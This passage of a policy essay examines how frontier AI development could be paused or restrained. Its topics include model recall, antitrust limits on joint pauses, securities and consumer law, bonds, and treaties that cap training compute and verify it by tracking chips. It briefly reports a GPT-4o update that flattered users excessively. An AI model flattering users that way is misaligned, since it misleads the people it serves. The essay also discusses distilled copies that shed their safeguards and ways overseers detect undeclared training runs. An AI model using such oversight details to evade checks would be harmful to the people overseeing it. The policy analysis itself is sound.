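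American regulators of medical devices face a milder form of this problem. Since 2022 they have been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. It can then make them without a new application, but needs approval for anything else. A plan for a frontier model might allow stricter filters and routine repairs, but require a new review before the company added tools or trained the model further in biology. Someone would have to audit how the company classified its updates. Further training can also have unexpected effects, so it is harder to approve in advance than a small adjustment to software that reads scans.

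### What a company can take back

A company can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, while a government needs weeks to bring troops home from abroad. In April 2025, OpenAI began removing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model had started to flatter users excessively. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for all its customers on the day it received the government's order. If a company can withdraw a model this easily, a mistaken approval does less damage, and a regulator can reasonably accept more uncertainty before launch.

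But customers keep the answers they received before a model was withdrawn, and a rival can train its own model on them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model. Such a copy does not reliably keep the original's safeguards. If the rival publishes the copy's parameters, some of the hosted model's abilities can no longer be recalled. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025.

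Recall fails almost at once with open-weight models. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people had already made too many copies. States have had a similar problem with leaked weapon designs, though someone with a design still has to build the weapon, while someone with a model's parameters needs only suitable computers to run it.

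### Rivals may not be free to agree

States can promise one another to wait, as Bryan's treaties show, but AI companies that made the same promise might break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between companies, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause closely resembles such an agreement.

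Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

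To trust a pause, companies would want to notify one another, check that everyone had stopped and punish cheats, but a plaintiff could use all of this to prove that they had an agreement. A pause without these measures would be legally safer, but rivals would have less reason to trust it.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, where most of the people at risk are not parties to any sale. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that a joint promise to slow down would look much worse to a court than an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. But joint research would not necessarily slow anyone down.

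*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies on September 18, 2026, over an alleged pact to slow development. The plaintiffs say much of the coordination took place on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Supportive public statements seem weak evidence of a pact, and companies may lawfully lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. But even a weak case is expensive to fight, and a company that loses must pay three times the damages.

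Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, and Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. Officials have also been doubtful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance.

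Just Security's article points out that guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. The article supports a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, which would let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI if they notified the Justice Department first. The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to address listed dangers, such as biological weapons or a substantial loss of human oversight. A court could still stop a delay that was likely to make those dangers worse. Senators had also sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

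Felstead's cleanest remedy is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem.

### A government above the company

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that one of a government's main jobs is to arrange cooperation that private parties would not manage alone. He would forbid dangerous AI development unless a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. National governments have no comparable authority above them, and Carlsmith worries that one powerful enough to control them all would be dangerous too.

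A state that wants others to believe its promise has to arrange some harm to itself if it breaks its word, whereas a company can make a promise that a court will enforce. So far, AI companies have seldom made their promises to slow down legally enforceable. Amodei presented Anthropic's latest measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. President Trump called September's White House accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times notes that it has no legal force.

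Securities law covers some of what companies tell investors. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month. If that was false and important to investors, they could sue without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The law does much less when a company changes its mind, because a company that truthfully announces a 14-day wait and openly drops it a year later has not lied. It does even less about vague promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, partly because the court saw such codes as aspirations.

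Shareholders can also recover damages only after losing money, and skipping a safety step may raise profits until something goes wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue without showing that investors lost money. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that a company could face claims under state AI laws, as well as securities, fraud or consumer law, if its safety documents contradict its marketing or its statements to investors.

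Consumer protection law can cover voluntary promises too. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, an analysis of AI companies' 2023 pledges to the White House, argues that the FTC can treat a broken pledge as deception. The agency considers the overall impression a pledge leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording may not protect a company. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

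A skipped test for biological weapons would make a harder case, because the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers. The FTC has also said that speculation about human extinction is well beyond its immediate concerns. One of its newer proposals might discourage some precautions. PYMNTS's *FTC Puts AI Developers at Center of Regulatory Crossfire* reports that the agency would treat undisclosed manipulation of an AI system's answers as deception, whatever the company's motive. A developer that secretly gave worse answers to questions about viruses might then have to disclose the practice or stop it.

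A contract is the most direct way to make a promise binding, but a safety framework is rarely a contract. The company usually doesn't promise anything to a particular party in exchange for something, and it reserves the right to change the text. It could instead sign a contract with an outside evaluator, promising to wait and to pay a set sum if it didn't. American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it, so that clause would need careful drafting. A bond required by law would avoid this problem.

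Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of slowing down, and public benefit status reduces that risk. Courts will usually accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, so a board could delay a profitable model for the public's sake. A member of the public could not force it to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

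Officials could also misuse this power, as opponents of approval warn. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could stop it. States that need several approvals spread the decision among bodies that can disagree, but a single agency with a veto would decide alone unless the law let a court or a second agency review its decisions.

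### Three ways of using the same model

A company that has finished a model could host it for customers, publish its parameters or keep it for its own research. Public promises work best for the hosted model, because everyone can see whether it is on sale. Slow preparation would not delay its release, because the company could launch it today. A law could instead require a published notice period, during which outside testers would examine the whole product. The company would also need an approved plan for updates and an outside reviewer who could order it to return to an earlier version. The number of customers could grow in stages as evidence from real use accumulated.

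A bond could discourage companies from ignoring the notice period. In the invented example from the first section, a company gained $400 million by skipping eight weeks of preparation. If it had posted a bond larger than that and was certain to forfeit it by launching early, it would have lost money by skipping the preparation. The bond would only need to be slightly larger than the gain because a public launch is impossible to hide.

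The decision to publish the parameters is more like a decision to go to war, so it makes sense to require several approvals beforehand. Restraints applied after release mostly fail. A fine might deter the next release, but it would not get the published parameters back, and a forfeited bond could not cover the damage from a pandemic. The company could host the model for six months first, so that testers could see how people misused it. It could also put the parameters in a form of escrow, where nobody could copy them out without a second key held by an outside body. These steps would delay real benefits to researchers and small companies, who use open-weight models to study AI and to keep their data private.

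If the company keeps the model for its own research, a public promise to wait restrains it very little, since outsiders cannot see it break the promise. But training still needs many chips, much as a bomb programme needs centrifuges. Governments could require notice or approval before large training runs and limit the computing power that companies use for research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one way to look for undeclared runs. An auditor sends calculations to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with something the company has not reported. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so evaluators inside the company would still have to check what the work was for. A bond would have to be much larger than one for a public launch, because the company might break its promise undetected.

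### When states are bound again

National rules do not bind foreign developers, so some proposals return to promises between governments. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Governments have done much less. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would give each side information without requiring either to wait.

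*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something far stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards AI much smarter than people, perhaps for decades. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using current models.

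Each government would enforce the limits on companies in its own territory and then have to convince the others that it had done so. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and spying. They would also restrict some research, and interview scientists and protect whistleblowers to detect violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

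Chip exports are easier to control than nuclear exports, which would help enforce such an agreement. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulations. A country that left the agreement could no longer import advanced chips, but it would still have those it had already bought.

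Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. Suppose a dangerous model needs eight times as much computation as the agreement allows, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After three years, a country could train the model without breaking the limit. Centrifuge limits lasted better because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms, but such research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a building full of chips.

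Whether two governments could keep such an agreement depends partly on what each thinks it would gain by racing. Carlsmith imagines a country that sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and perhaps 10% if neither rushes. The country has reason to race if its rival does, but if the rival waits, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning. Each government would want to wait as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would race whatever the other did.

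Defenders of the comparison with states can accept most of the differences between governments and companies and treat the state cases as a list of what a law has to supply. A software launch has no slow stage, but a notice period would create one, and a legislature can appoint the independent reviewer that a company lacks. Defenders can also point out that training still depends on expensive buildings that governments can find and inspect.

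The last of these arguments rests on an assumption that may not hold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says its case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to train large models across scattered sites. METR found that more training computation does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. If better methods explain more of that progress, governments will learn less from counting chips about how close a developer is to a dangerous model. They would still learn something, because the AI systems that search for better methods need chips.
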